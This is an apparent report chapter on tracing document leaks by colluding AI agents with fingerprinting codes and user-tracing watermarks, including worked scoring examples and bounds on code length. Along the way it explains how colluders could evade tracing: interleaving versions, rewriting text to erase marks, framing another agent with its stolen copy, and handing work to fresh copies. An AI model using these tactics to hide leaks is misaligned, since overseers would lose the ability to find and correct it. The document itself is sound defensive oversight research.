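Sometimes an overseer has only the leaked document and no useful log. If every agent read the same text, the leak could have come from any of them. To tell the agents apart, the overseer can give each one a slightly different version beforehand and record who received which.

A lone leaker is then easy to find, but colluders can compare their versions and publish a mixture that matches none of them. Mathematicians developed fingerprinting codes to combat film and software piracy, and these codes can trace even a mixture to one of the colluders. Unlike most of the methods in earlier sections, they have a proven limit on false accusations even when the agents collude.

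### Marked versions and mixtures

Dan Boneh and James Shaw presented the idea at a cryptography conference in 1995. The full paper, *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (Boneh and Shaw, 1998), considers a distributor who marks every copy of a program, document, song or video and registers it to a buyer. *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme* (Blayer and Tassa) explains how this works for a film. The distributor cuts the film into short segments, makes two almost identical variants of each, and gives every buyer a different sequence of variants. If 0 stands for one variant and 1 for the other, each buyer's sequence is a string of bits, called a codeword.

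An overseer at the company with twenty copies of one model could do the same with the quarterly accounts. The overseer picks L places in the document where either of two variants would do, such as "revenue rose" or "revenue increased", or a footnote above or below its table. When copy 7 opens the file, the server fills in the L places according to copy 7's codeword. The server could mark the results of searches and database queries in the same way.

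Suppose copies 7 and 9 compare their versions. Where the versions differ, the two agents know they have found a mark. Where the versions agree, the agents see only ordinary text. The marking assumption is that colluders can change a mark only where their own versions differ. For colluders C with codewords x, the leaked word y must therefore satisfy

yᵢ ∈ {xⱼᵢ : j ∈ C} at every place i

If two colluders' versions differ at d places, they can make 2^d different mixtures.

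Colluders might also delete a marked phrase or write something new in its place. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues list four forms of the assumption, which differ in which of these changes they allow. With only two variants at each place, all four are equivalent, because colluders whose versions differ at a place already hold both variants. If they make that place unreadable, the overseer can count it as a 0 or a 1, since they could have published either.

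### Why certainty is impossible

No code with two variants at each position can guarantee catching a guilty agent without ever accusing an innocent one, even with three agents and two colluders.

To see why, give agents A, B and C any three codewords, and let m be the word that has the majority's bit at each place. For example:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
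| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority word m | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B could have published m. Where their bits agree, their shared bit is the majority bit among the three agents, so m contains it, as the marking assumption requires. Where their bits differ, they may publish either. The same reasoning applies to A and C, and to B and C.

An overseer who finds m therefore can't rule out any of the three pairs. A is innocent if B and C did it, B is innocent if A and C did it, and C is innocent if A and B did it, so the overseer can only be sure of not accusing an innocent agent by accusing nobody. This is true for codewords of any length, so making them longer doesn't help.

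Using more variants might help. Blayer and Tassa note that a code can be free of error only if each place has more variants than there are colluders. If A, B and C each had a different last digit in the revenue figure, and colluders could publish only digits they had seen, the leaked digit would identify a colluder. But colluders who notice that their digits differ can substitute another digit, which may belong to an innocent agent. Škorić and colleagues add that one such code, designed for larger groups of colluders, needs an impractical number of variants.

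The other solution is to accept a small chance of error. Where A's and B's bits differ, C's bit decides the majority, so A and B can produce m only by guessing C's bit at every such place. If the overseer chose each bit by a coin toss, and A's and B's versions differ at 50 places, the chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 2^50, or about one in a thousand trillion. This works only if the codewords are random and secret.

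### Boneh and Shaw's code

Boneh and Shaw used chance sparingly. Their basic code for n agents divides the places into n − 1 blocks of equal size. With four agents it looks like this:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | all 1s | all 1s | all 1s |
| Agent 2 | all 0s | all 1s | all 1s |
| Agent 3 | all 0s | all 0s | all 1s |
| Agent 4 | all 0s | all 0s | all 0s |

The overseer then scatters the places through the document in a secret random order, so the colluders don't know which block a place belongs to.

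Only agent 2 has different bits in blocks 1 and 2. If agent 2 is innocent, the colluders can't tell the two blocks apart, so they should publish about the same share of 1s in each. A large gap is evidence against agent 2. Likewise, a large gap between blocks 2 and 3 is evidence against agent 3. Any 1 in block 1 must have come from agent 1, and any 0 in block 3 from agent 4.

Suppose agents 2 and 4 collude and toss a coin to choose each bit where their versions differ. Block 1 of the leak contains only 0s, because both agents have 0s there. Blocks 2 and 3 are each about half 1s. The overseer can identify agent 2 from the jump in 1s after block 1, and agent 4 from the 0s in block 3. Blocks 2 and 3 look alike, so the overseer has no reason to accuse agent 3.

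This code works however many agents collude, but the number of places grows faster than the cube of the number of agents. Boneh and Shaw also built a code that is much shorter when only a few agents collude. *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) reduced that length to roughly its square root.

### Tardos's scheme

Gábor Tardos made the codewords themselves random. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2018) describes a later version of his scheme.

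1. For each place i, the overseer draws a bias pᵢ between 0 and 1 from the arcsine distribution, which has density f(p) = 1 / (π√(p(1 − p))). The scheme excludes values very close to 0 or 1 and rescales the density to make up for this.
2. For each agent j and each place i, the overseer gives the agent a 1 with probability pᵢ and otherwise a 0. Each draw is independent.
3. When a leak appears, the overseer reads the word y from it and scores each agent at each place using the weights below.
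4. The overseer adds up each agent's scores and accuses every agent whose total is above a threshold Z.

| | Agent has 1 | Agent has 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Leak has 1 | +√((1 − p)/p) | −√(p/(1 − p)) |
| Leak has 0 | −√((1 − p)/p) | +√(p/(1 − p)) |

Tardos's original scheme used only the top row and ignored places where the leak had a 0. Škorić and two other colleagues later added the bottom row, its mirror image, which allows shorter codes.

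The overseer can draw biases from the arcsine distribution by picking an angle at random between 0 and 90 degrees and squaring its sine. The biases cluster near 0 and 1, with about 41% below 0.1 or above 0.9. Where the bias is that close to 0 or 1, nearly every agent has the same variant, so if the rare variant appears in the leak, the few agents that have it are easy to pick out.

Under these weights, a rarer match earns more points. At a place with p = 0.1, about one agent in ten has a 1. If the leak has a 1 there, an agent that also has a 1 gains 3 points, and an agent with a 0 loses a third of a point. At a place with p = 0.5, an agent gains 1 point for a match and loses 1 for a mismatch.

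Laarhoven (2019) stresses in *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* that the biases must stay secret. Two colluders who knew the biases could halve their average combined score by publishing the more common variant wherever their versions differed.

### Six places by hand

Suppose the overseer marks six places for four copies of the model, and copies 7 and 9 collude. The biases here are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

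| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias p | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Copy 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy 7 (colluder) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy 9 (colluder) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Copies 7 and 9 have the same bits at places 2, 5 and 6, so those bits appear unchanged in the leak. At places 1, 3 and 4 they had a choice, which gave them eight possible mixtures, and they chose a 1 each time. The scores are:

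| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 4 | −0.33 | −2.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 | +0.33 | −4.00 |
| Copy 7 (colluder) | +3.00 | +0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | +0.33 | +4.33 |
| Copy 9 (colluder) | −0.33 | +0.50 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.33 | +1.00 |
| Copy 12 | −0.33 | +0.50 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.33 | +3.00 |

If the overseer had only counted matches, guilty copy 7 and innocent copy 12 would have tied at five out of six. The weights separate them because copy 7 had the rare 1 at place 1. With a threshold of 4, the overseer accuses only copy 7.

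That result is correct but lucky. Copy 9 is guilty and scores less than copy 12. An innocent agent could also have scored as high as copy 7 by matching the leak at places 1, 2, 5 and 6 and at one or both of places 3 and 4. The probability of this is

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.043

In a company with 18 innocent copies, 0.8 of them would do so on average. A usable code typically needs hundreds of places or more, so six are far too few.

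### Why an innocent agent's score averages zero

More places help because innocent and guilty scores grow at different rates. Take a place with bias p where the leak has a 1. An innocent agent has a 1 there with probability p, so its average score is

p√((1 − p)/p) − (1 − p)√(p/(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p)) − √(p(1 − p)) = 0

If the leak has a 0, every score changes sign and the average is still zero. The colluders choose what to leak, but they can't change this average because they have never seen the innocent agent's bit, which the overseer drew separately. The squared score averages 1 at every place, so an innocent agent's total over L places has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √L.

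Colluders can't avoid suspicion in the same way, because they have to publish what they hold wherever their versions all agree. Suppose there are two of them. Averaged over the arcsine distribution, the places where both have a 1 add 1/π to their combined score per place in the document, and the places where both have a 0 add another 1/π. The arcsine distribution has exactly the shape needed to ensure that, where their versions differ, their choice makes no difference to the combined score on average, as long as they don't know the biases. Their combined score grows by an average of about 2/π, or 0.64, per place. Over 400 places it averages about 255, so the higher of the two scores averages at least 127, while an innocent agent's score has a standard deviation of 20.

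Tardos proved two guarantees, which Blayer and Tassa restate. The probability of accusing any particular innocent agent is below a chosen limit ε, however many agents collude, as long as the colluders haven't seen that agent's version. The probability of missing every colluder is also small, but only if there are no more colluders than the overseer designed the code for.

The detector in the earlier example accused about ten innocent agents in a workforce of 1,000. With ε set at one in a million, a fingerprinting code has a less than 0.1% chance of accusing any innocent agent in that workforce. The code also works when the suspects have identical weights, because the overseer marked each agent's copy of the document differently.

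A fingerprinting code cannot guarantee catching every colluder, because the group can leak one member's copy unedited, and that leak contains no trace of the other colluders (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024, *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*).

Blayer and Tassa think an overseer can accept catching none of the colluders half the time or more, because pirates tend to repeat their actions and will be caught eventually. This argument is weaker for AI agents, since an instance may leak one document and stop running an hour later.

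### When agents rewrite what they read

A language model can rewrite a report in seconds, whereas a film pirate can't easily reshoot a scene. If the agents holding copies 7 and 9 reword a sentence that is identical in both, they may destroy a mark they never noticed, which breaks the marking assumption. An agent can do this unintentionally by summarising the report.

Rewriting helps guilty agents escape, but it doesn't incriminate innocent ones, whose scores still average zero because the overseer drew their variants independently of whatever the rewritten text contains. Some codes, including those Cohen and colleagues use, can tolerate the loss of a fixed share of the marks, but a short summary may leave hardly any marks.

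The overseer could put the marks in the content instead of the wording, by varying the order of a list or the rounding of a figure. These marks would survive rewriting better, but they might interfere with the work. Two honest copies trying to reconcile the accounts would notice that their figures didn't match, and might waste time investigating or report a fault.

Very short leaks are also hard to trace this way. The revenue figure alone has room for at most one or two marks, so a code could help trace a leaked copy of the full accounts but not a forum post containing one number.

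A single agent can also collect several versions. Laarhoven and de Weger count each marked version as a separate user, so a person who holds several counts as several colluders. If copy 7 starts ten helpers and each opens the accounts, copy 7 may end up with eleven versions to compare, and the code must withstand eleven colluders instead of one. The overseer can prevent this by giving an agent the same version each time it opens the file, and giving that version to any helpers it starts. An agent could still collect several versions by passing work on through an unrecorded channel.

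### What researchers have tried

No published study appears to have used Boneh and Shaw's or Tardos's codes to mark the documents or tool results that agents read. The closest study is *SkillCODER* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which marks agent skills, the written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, such as reviewing code. Developers sell skills, and some buyers resell them without permission.

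Huang and colleagues give each buyer a version of the skill with different coded word choices. One version tells the agent to write "ledger" where another tells it to write "registry". A developer who suspects that an online service uses a stolen skill sends it questions containing a secret cue. An agent working from a marked skill should respond with the coded words, which identify the buyer. In tests with sixteen buyers, six language models and three agent frameworks, the method identified the right buyer 99.3% of the time.

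This accuracy is for a single dishonest buyer. With up to three colluding, the developer could still recognise the skill at least 86.4% of the time, but identified buyers less accurately. The method uses a Hadamard code, whose codewords differ from one another in at least half of their positions. This makes the code good at correcting random errors, but colluders don't choose their changes at random.

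In a standard Hadamard code with four places, for example, 0000, 0101 and 0011 are three of the codewords. If the buyers who hold them compare versions and publish the rarer variant wherever they disagree, the result is 0110, which is also a codeword. If an innocent buyer holds that codeword, the match is perfect and the developer has no reason to doubt it. The same trick works at length 32, which Huang and colleagues used. With Tardos's random codewords, three colluders could frame a fourth buyer this way only by luck.

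Other researchers have applied collusion-resistant codes to AI models themselves. *BlackCATT* (2026) and *ZK-Trace* (2026) use Tardos codes to trace leaked copies of a model that several organisations trained together. *BlackCATT* reports no false accusations in its experiments with a false-accusation limit of one in a million. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) gives each of 2,048 model copies its own set of secret test questions and answers, and identifies leakers almost perfectly when three recipients collude. These methods identify the organisation that leaked a model, but an overseer needs to know which running agent leaked a document. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) plants secret signals in what agents read, but it uses them to find the account behind an agent and does not use a collusion-resistant code.

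### What a conviction proves

When a fingerprinting code traces a leak to copy 4, it shows that copy 4's version of the document was used in the leak. The limit ε covers only the chance that an unused version happens to resemble the leak, not the chance that another agent obtained copy 4's version and published it.

A fingerprint can point to an agent that didn't leak the data, because agents routinely pass information to each other. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) describes how sensitive data can reach the wrong agent during ordinary teamwork, with no compromised agent and no malicious prompt. *PRISM* (2026) gives the example of a team of agents debugging software. One agent reads a secret key from a settings file into their shared context, and any of the others may later repeat it. If ten agents see the key and each independently has a 5% chance of repeating it, the chance that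 at least one does is about 40%. An overseer who had given each reader a differently marked copy of the file would trace the leak to the agent that opened it, even if another agent had repeated the key.

Colluders can exploit this to frame another agent. If copy 9 finds copy 4's version of the accounts in a shared folder and publishes it unedited, the code will almost certainly accuse copy 4. Copy 9 didn't use its own version, so its score averages zero, like an innocent agent's. Tardos's proof doesn't rule this out, because it protects an agent only if the colluders don't have that agent's version. Stealing a version is much easier than trying to guess the agent's codeword.

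Shared logins cause a similar problem, because a server that chooses the version by login gives every agent using that login the same version. A marked document on OpenAI's package server would have identified only the credential that many of the agents shared. An agent using a stolen credential would receive the victim's version, and leaking it would incriminate the victim. The server should therefore choose the version by the session or sandbox that the request comes from.

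The list of codewords needs even more protection, because an agent that read it could make any other agent's version. The agents in the July intrusion gained administrator rights on the package server, so a list kept there would have been useless as evidence.

After matching a leak to copy 4's version, the overseer still has to trace where that version went. The log may show that copy 4 posted it, or that copy 9 opened the folder where copy 4 had saved it. The server could make this easier by re-marking files each time an agent opens them. Copy 9 would then receive copy 4's saved file with copy 9's own marks, and the leak would point to copy 9 as the last agent to open the file. But if copy 4 pasted the text into a message, copy 9 would receive copy 4's marks unless the overseer's software also re-marked messages.

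## How many colluders a fingerprinting code can withstand

If one agent out of 1,000 leaks a document on its own, ten marked places are enough to identify it, because ten bits give every agent a different codeword. If five agents mix their versions, the overseer needs at least several hundred marked places, and if twenty agents do, it needs more than ten thousand. The number of places required grows with the square of the number of colluders.

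### Why the length grows with the square

In Tardos's scheme, an innocent agent's score over L places averages zero, with a standard deviation of √L. The colluders' combined score rises by about 2/π per place, regardless of how many colluders there are.

To see why, take a place with bias p where z of the c colluders have a 1. If they publish a 1, their combined score there is

(z − cp) / √(p(1 − p))

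Averaging this over p means multiplying it by the probability that exactly z colluders have a 1 and by the arcsine density, then integrating. Apart from a constant factor, the product is the derivative of p^z(1 − p)^(c − z). If the colluders' versions differ, that expression is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so its derivative integrates to zero. Publishing a 0 instead only changes the sign. If all c colluders have a 1, the expression is p^c, which rises from 0 to 1, and such places add 1/π to the average combined score. Places where they all have a 0 add another 1/π.

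Twenty colluders therefore share the same total as two. After L places, an average colluder has a score of

2L / (πc)

Doubling the number of colluders halves this score, but the scores of innocent agents vary as much as before. Because that variation grows only as the square root of the number of places, the overseer needs four times as many places to make up for the halving.

The exact length depends on the threshold Z for an accusation. If scores follow a normal distribution, an innocent agent's chance of exceeding Z is at most e^(−Z²/2L). Let ε now stand for the chance of accusing any innocent agent at all, so that each of the n agents may have a chance of at most ε/n. This requires Z = √(2L ln(n/ε)). If the colluders' average score reaches Z, at least one of them must have reached it. Setting 2L/(πc) equal to Z and solving for L gives

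L = (π²/2) c² ln(n/ε)

or about 4.93 c² ln(n/ε). Laarhoven and de Weger proved that this length is enough for large groups, without assuming that the scores are normal.

The total number of agents affects the code's length much less than the number of colluders does. With ε = 0.001, going from 1,000 agents to a million makes the code only 50% longer. Similarly, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* that, for watermarks in generated text, the length needed to identify a single user grows with the logarithm of the number of users.

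### How many places it takes

Tardos's original proof required 100c² ln(n/ε) places. Tardos also showed that the length of any code must grow with c², so later work could reduce only the constant. Laarhoven and de Weger reduced it to 23.79 for any group of two or more. For large groups, the best possible constant is 2, as Huang and Moulin (2010) found in *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* and Amiri and Tardos found separately.

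For 1,000 agents and ε = 0.001, these formulas give:

| Length | Where it holds | 5 colluders | 20 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100c² ln(n/ε) | two or more colluders | 34,500 | 553,000 |
| 23.79c² ln(n/ε) | two or more colluders | 8,200 | 131,500 |
| (π²/2)c² ln(n/ε) | large c | 1,700 | 27,300 |
| 2c² ln(n/ε) | large c | 690 | 11,100 |

The two smaller constants are limits for large c, so an overseer who expects five colluders can't count on 1,700 places being enough, let alone 690. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with 25 colluders among a million users, where the provable constant is still 8.46. In practice, though, codes often make fewer errors than the proofs allow for.

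The best possible constant is 2, as Laarhoven and de Weger (2013) state in *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited*. Some papers print it as 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, including the Laarhoven and de Weger paper that proves the 23.79 and *Dynamic Traitor Tracing for Arbitrary Alphabets* by Laarhoven, Oosterwijk and Doumen (2012). The confusion seems to come from mixing two kinds of logarithm.

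Huang and Moulin work with capacity, which is the most information about the colluders' identity that each place can reliably provide. For large c, it is

1 / (2c² ln 2) bits per place

or about 0.72/c². With five colluders, that is 0.029 bits. In the example, n/ε is one million, and picking one item out of a million takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Dividing 20 by 0.029 gives about 690 places, as in the table. In general,

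L = 2c² ln 2 × log₂(n/ε) = 2c² ln(n/ε)

because log₂ x equals ln x / ln 2. The constant 2 ln 2 is therefore right in front of log₂, but these papers put it in front of ln. For five colluders, their version would give about 480 places, which is fewer than any code can manage according to the capacity formula.

### The colluders' best attack

The best attack for a large group is interleaving, in which the colluders pick one member at random at each place and publish that member's version. Huang and Moulin proved, under a mild assumption about how colluders choose, that no other attack gives the overseer less information when the group is large. They also proved that the arcsine distribution is the overseer's best choice against interleaving.

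Laarhoven (2013), in *Dynamic Traitor Tracing Schemes, Revisited*, explains why interleaving works so well. With interleaving, the chance that the group publishes a 1 rises by 1/c for each additional colluder who has a 1, so no single colluder's bit makes much difference. If the group instead publishes a 1 whenever any member has one, the chance jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as one colluder has a 1. An overseer who knew this rule in advance could choose biases that exploit the jump, and for large groups the code length would grow only in proportion to c. With twenty colluders, the code could be about a twentieth as long as the one needed against interleaving.

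Majority voting is also a much weaker attack than interleaving. Furon and Pérez-Freire (2009), in *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes*, warn that testing a code against majority or minority votes can make it look far better than it is.

Colluders can interleave their copies without knowing that the copies are marked. Furon and Pérez-Freire put colluders who do this in the weakest of their four classes, because the colluders can agree beforehand on who will supply each piece and never compare versions. Agents that reassemble a long document by taking each sentence from whichever copy is at hand would do much the same by accident.

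### More colluders than planned

The overseer has to choose the code's length before knowing how many agents will collude. Suppose the overseer plans for five colluders and marks 1,700 places, which puts the threshold at about 217 points. If ten agents interleave their versions, each scores about 108 points on average. The standard deviation is 41 points for an innocent agent's score and about the same for a colluder's, so the chance that any of the ten reaches the threshold is roughly 4%.

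The innocent agents are as safe as before. The overseer simply has nobody to accuse, and Huang and Moulin explicitly allow for this outcome.

Some codes use a few chosen bias values instead of the arcsine distribution. These codes can be much shorter for small groups, but Furon and Pérez-Freire warn that they become unreliable when the group is larger than planned. Laarhoven and de Weger suggest that the arcsine distribution may be better when c is uncertain, because it still has a good chance of catching a group slightly larger than expected. The arcsine distribution therefore seems safer for AI agents, whose numbers can change within minutes.

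### Why one leak guarantees only one culprit

Even a long enough code can guarantee catching only one colluder from a single leak, because the group can publish one member's version unedited. In Laarhoven and colleagues' simulation of 25 colluders, many members crossed the threshold when the group interleaved its versions, but only one did when the group published that member's version. The group's combined score was about 72,000 in both cases.

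### Searching for groups instead of individuals

Scoring 1,000 agents one at a time across 1,700 places takes 1.7 million additions, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The overseer could instead look for the group of agents that best explains the leak, but the number of possible groups soon becomes too large to check as group size increases. Among 1,000 agents, there are about 500,000 pairs, 8 trillion groups of five, and 3 × 10^41 groups of twenty.

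Testing groups of suspects can extract more information from each place than scoring individuals. Laarhoven (2014), in *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing*, calculated that it extracts more than twice as much against a large number of colluders known to use majority voting. Against interleaving, however, the advantage vanishes as the number of colluders grows, and both methods have a capacity of about 0.72/c². The search over groups, which takes a lot of computation, is therefore least useful against interleaving, the attack that skilled colluders would choose. It makes more sense for pairs, or for a shortlist of suspects that the overseer has drawn up from logs.

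### New marks after every leak

An overseer who sees a series of leaks can change the marks after each one. Suppose one agent out of 1,000 keeps leaking. The overseer gives half the agents one version and half another, sees which version leaks, and then splits the half that received it in the same way. After ten leaks, only one suspect remains.

Amos Fiat and Tamir Tassa extended this idea to groups. Their scheme follows several suspect groups at once and gives each its own version, so it needs 2c + 1 versions at each place. As Laarhoven and colleagues describe it, the scheme catches all c colluders among n agents in c log₂ n + c rounds, with no chance of a false accusation. Catching five colluders among 1,000 agents takes 11 versions at each place and about 55 rounds, while catching twenty takes 41 versions and about 220 rounds. The proof that certainty is impossible applies to codes with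 two versions per place, so it doesn't rule out this scheme.

The dynamic Tardos scheme of Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues needs only two equally good ways of writing a phrase, whereas 41 may be hard to find. It keeps Tardos's scoring rule, but the overseer updates the scores after every place and cuts off any agent as soon as its score passes the threshold Z. The colluders' combined score still rises by about 2/π per place. No colluder's score can get far past Z before the agent loses access, so the overseer will have cut off all c colluders after about πcZ/2 places. Sacrificing one member no longer protects the others, because another colluder has to take over as soon as the overseer cuts that one off.

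Catching every colluder takes only slightly more places than catching at least one. In the example with 25 colluders among a million users, 109,585 places are enough to catch at least one colluder with 99.9% probability, and 116,561 are enough to catch them all. Laarhoven later reduced the number needed to catch them all to 114,204. In the simulations, the overseer caught all 25 in fewer than 95,000 places.

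The scheme can also handle delays. If the overseer sees each leaked place only after sending out eight more, ignoring those eight after every cut-off adds at most 200 places. Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues also describe a variant that doesn't need a good estimate of c and catches small groups early.

These schemes suit pay television, where pirates have to keep broadcasting and the broadcaster can watch the pirate channel. An overseer of AI agents would need colluders that leak repeatedly in a place the overseer can see. Some colluders might do this. The agents in the July intrusion kept posting to a board on OpenAI's own server, so an overseer who had marked what they read could have scored the copied passages day by day. But if a group sends one document to a private address and then stops, being able to change the marks doesn't help the overseer.

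### Short-lived copies and rewritten text

Some of the assumptions behind these codes fit AI agents well. A file server can mark every document automatically, so an overseer can add up scores across documents and treat several reports leaked by the same agents as one long text.

The c² law is a serious obstacle because copies of an agent are so easy to start. If 700 out of 10,000 agents pooled their versions of a document, even the shortest possible code would need almost 16 million places. The group that attacked Hugging Face had about 700 agents. Fingerprinting codes look hopeless against a group of that size, though they look practical against a handful of colluders.

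Giving an agent and all its helpers the same version keeps c low, but the overseer can then trace a leak only to that family and has to find the individual agent some other way. This would have helped little in July, because OpenAI had started the agents separately.

Dynamic tracing is also weaker when agents are short-lived. A colluder can stop before its score gets high and pass its notes to a new copy, whose score starts at zero. To prevent this, the overseer would have to know which copy each new one replaced and give it that copy's version and score.

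The marking assumption is the least realistic assumption for agents, because they can easily rewrite text. Suppose rewriting destroys half the marks. If the overseer can tell which marks are missing, the code has to be twice as long. If the missing marks look like random bits instead, the colluders' scores rise half as fast while innocent agents' scores vary as much as before, so the code has to be four times as long. Against five colluders, a code of 1,700 places would have to grow to 3,400 in the first case and 6,800 in the second.

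*SemTrace* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well marks in the content of a text survive rewriting. For each research paper, the team chose 12 pairs of true facts from it and hid an instruction in the PDF telling an AI reviewer to mention a particular fact from each pair. On average, a detector could read nearly 11 of the 12 choices from the finished review, and 9 to 10.6 after paraphrasing. Almost all the choices it read were correct.

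But with only ten readable marks per document, an overseer would need about 70 such leaks to catch one of five colluders, even with the best possible code. Zhang and colleagues also marked only one version of each paper and did not test collusion. Their marks reach the review only if the reviewing agent follows the hidden instruction. A colluding agent that noticed the instruction could ignore it or choose the other facts.

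## Watermarks that trace text to colluding users

Fingerprinting codes mark the text an agent reads. A company that hosts a model can also watermark the text the model writes, by influencing its choice of words. If copy 7 paraphrases the quarterly accounts, it may destroy the marks in the original, but its new sentences can carry a watermark.

Cohen and colleagues designed a watermark that can identify a user even when several users splice their outputs together. They believed it was the first for language models that was secure against any kind of collusion. The users are people with accounts at a service like ChatGPT. In one example, a scammer uses a chatbot to court victims and ask them for money. Detecting that a machine wrote the messages helps little, because the scammer can move to another messaging platform, but tracing the messages to the scammer's account would let the chatbot's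 provider close it.

### Marked or not marked

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. Cohen and colleagues build on a kind of watermark that makes this draw using numbers computed from a secret key instead of random ones. Someone with the key can recompute these numbers and check whether a text follows them more closely than it would by chance. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell the marked text from the model's ordinary output, a property cryptographers call undetectability.

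Such a watermark only shows whether a text is marked. To also identify the user who generated it, a provider could give each user a separate key and try every key on a suspicious text. Cohen and colleagues reject this for a service like ChatGPT because even detecting the watermark would require trying more than 180 million keys, one for each monthly user ChatGPT reportedly had at the time.

### Two keys for each bit

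Their scheme instead gives each user a codeword of L bits and uses 2L keys, with one key for 0 and another for 1 at each position. To write for a user, the system picks a position at random, looks up the user's bit there, and writes a passage with the matching key. It repeats these steps until the response is finished.

To read the codeword, the overseer tries all 2L keys on the text. If the key for 1 at some position detects a mark but the key for 0 doesn't, the bit there is 1. If neither key detects a mark, the bit is missing.

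The codewords come from a fingerprinting code, which protects the scheme against collusion. Suppose copies 7 and 9 have the four-bit codewords below and publish a text spliced from their outputs.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 7's codeword | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy 9's codeword | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keys that detect a mark | key for 1 | key for 0 | both | neither |
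| Bit the overseer reads | 1 | 0 | 0 | missing |

At position 3, passages from both copies survived, so both keys detect a mark, and the scheme records a 0 whenever that happens. Either bit would be acceptable there, because each belongs to one of the colluders. The overseer then runs the code's tracing procedure on the recovered bits.

The marking assumption is much safer here than it was for marked documents. Both colluders' copies have a 1 at positions 1 and 4, so the system never used the keys for 0 at those positions when writing for them. The colluders have seen nothing that depends on those keys, so their published text is very unlikely to match the keys. They can leave a position blank by rewriting the text, but they can't turn its 1 into a 0.

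Watermarks without this protection can fail badly. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) reports that averaging just two people's copies of a recording severely degraded tracing in all five systems tested. For text, *Pin It on Anyone* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) shows that someone with several accounts can make existing watermarks that carry user IDs point to an innocent account. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their theorem's conditions, colluders have only a negligible chance of framing anyone whose outputs they haven't used, or of escaping identification altogether.

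### Which text can carry a mark

One condition for tracing a text to a user is that enough of the marked text survives. Cohen and colleagues divide each response into blocks, which are stretches of text just unpredictable enough for the basic watermark to be detectable. One block is enough to show that a text is marked, but to identify a user, the published text must contain passages that approximate at least k blocks, where k is much larger than one. The blocks can come from many separate responses, in any order, with other writing in between.

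Predictable text can't carry a watermark. If a user asks for the Gettysburg Address, a good model has only one correct word to choose at each step, so the watermarking key can't influence the choice. A detector that found a mark in the output would also find one in every other copy of the speech.

For one existing watermark, Cohen and colleagues give an exact rule. A passage of ℓ tokens counts as a block if

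−log₂(probability the model gave the passage) ≥ (8 / ln 2) λ √ℓ

The left side measures, in bits, how surprising the passage is. As the security parameter λ grows, the scheme's chance of failure falls exponentially, but each block has to contain more surprise.

Earlier proofs covered only one response to one prompt, but an agent calls its model many times and feeds the model's earlier output back into it. Cohen and colleagues show why this matters with an artificial watermark that switches off when the prompt already contains marked text. It works perfectly for a single prompt but fails on the next one. They proved that the watermark with the rule above remains reliable over many prompts, but only if blocks survive essentially word for word.

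They also conjectured that a sturdier watermark would remain reliable, and *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) proved this for a slightly modified version. The detector will still find the mark if an attacker who has seen many marked outputs changes any fixed share of the hidden bits below half. The proof covers substitutions but not insertions or deletions, which are common when people edit text. Recovering the hidden bits from text also introduces errors that count toward this limit, so the detector tolerates fewer changes by the attacker.

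### Filling the positions

With c colluders among n users, the number of surviving blocks needed is of the order of

c² log²(c) log(n) λ

The c² comes from the fingerprinting code, as in the previous section. The rest of the calculation is like throwing balls into bins, where each surviving block is a ball that lands in one of L bins at random because the system chose the block's position at random.

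After k blocks, the chance that a given position is still empty is about e^(−k/L). For the chance that any of the L positions is empty to be at most e^(−λ), the overseer needs

k = L(ln L + λ)

The code for five colluders among 1,000 agents had 1,704 positions. With λ = 7, which allows a failure about once in 1,100 attempts, filling all of them takes about 24,600 blocks. Most of these blocks are wasted because they land in positions that earlier blocks have already filled.

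If the overseer can tolerate a share δ of the positions being empty, a different formula applies:

k = L ln(1 / (δ − √((λ + ln 2) / 2L)))

The square root is a safety margin for bad luck. With δ = 1/2, it comes to about 0.05, and the overseer needs only about 1,350 blocks. If L stays the same, raising the security level λ to 128, which is more usual in cryptography, increases the 24,600 blocks to about 231,000 but the 1,350 only to about 2,000.

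L can't really stay at 1,704 if half the positions may be missing, though. Tracing then needs a longer code designed to tolerate erasures. The one that Cohen and colleagues use has a length proportional to

(c ln c)² ln(n) λ / (1 − δ)

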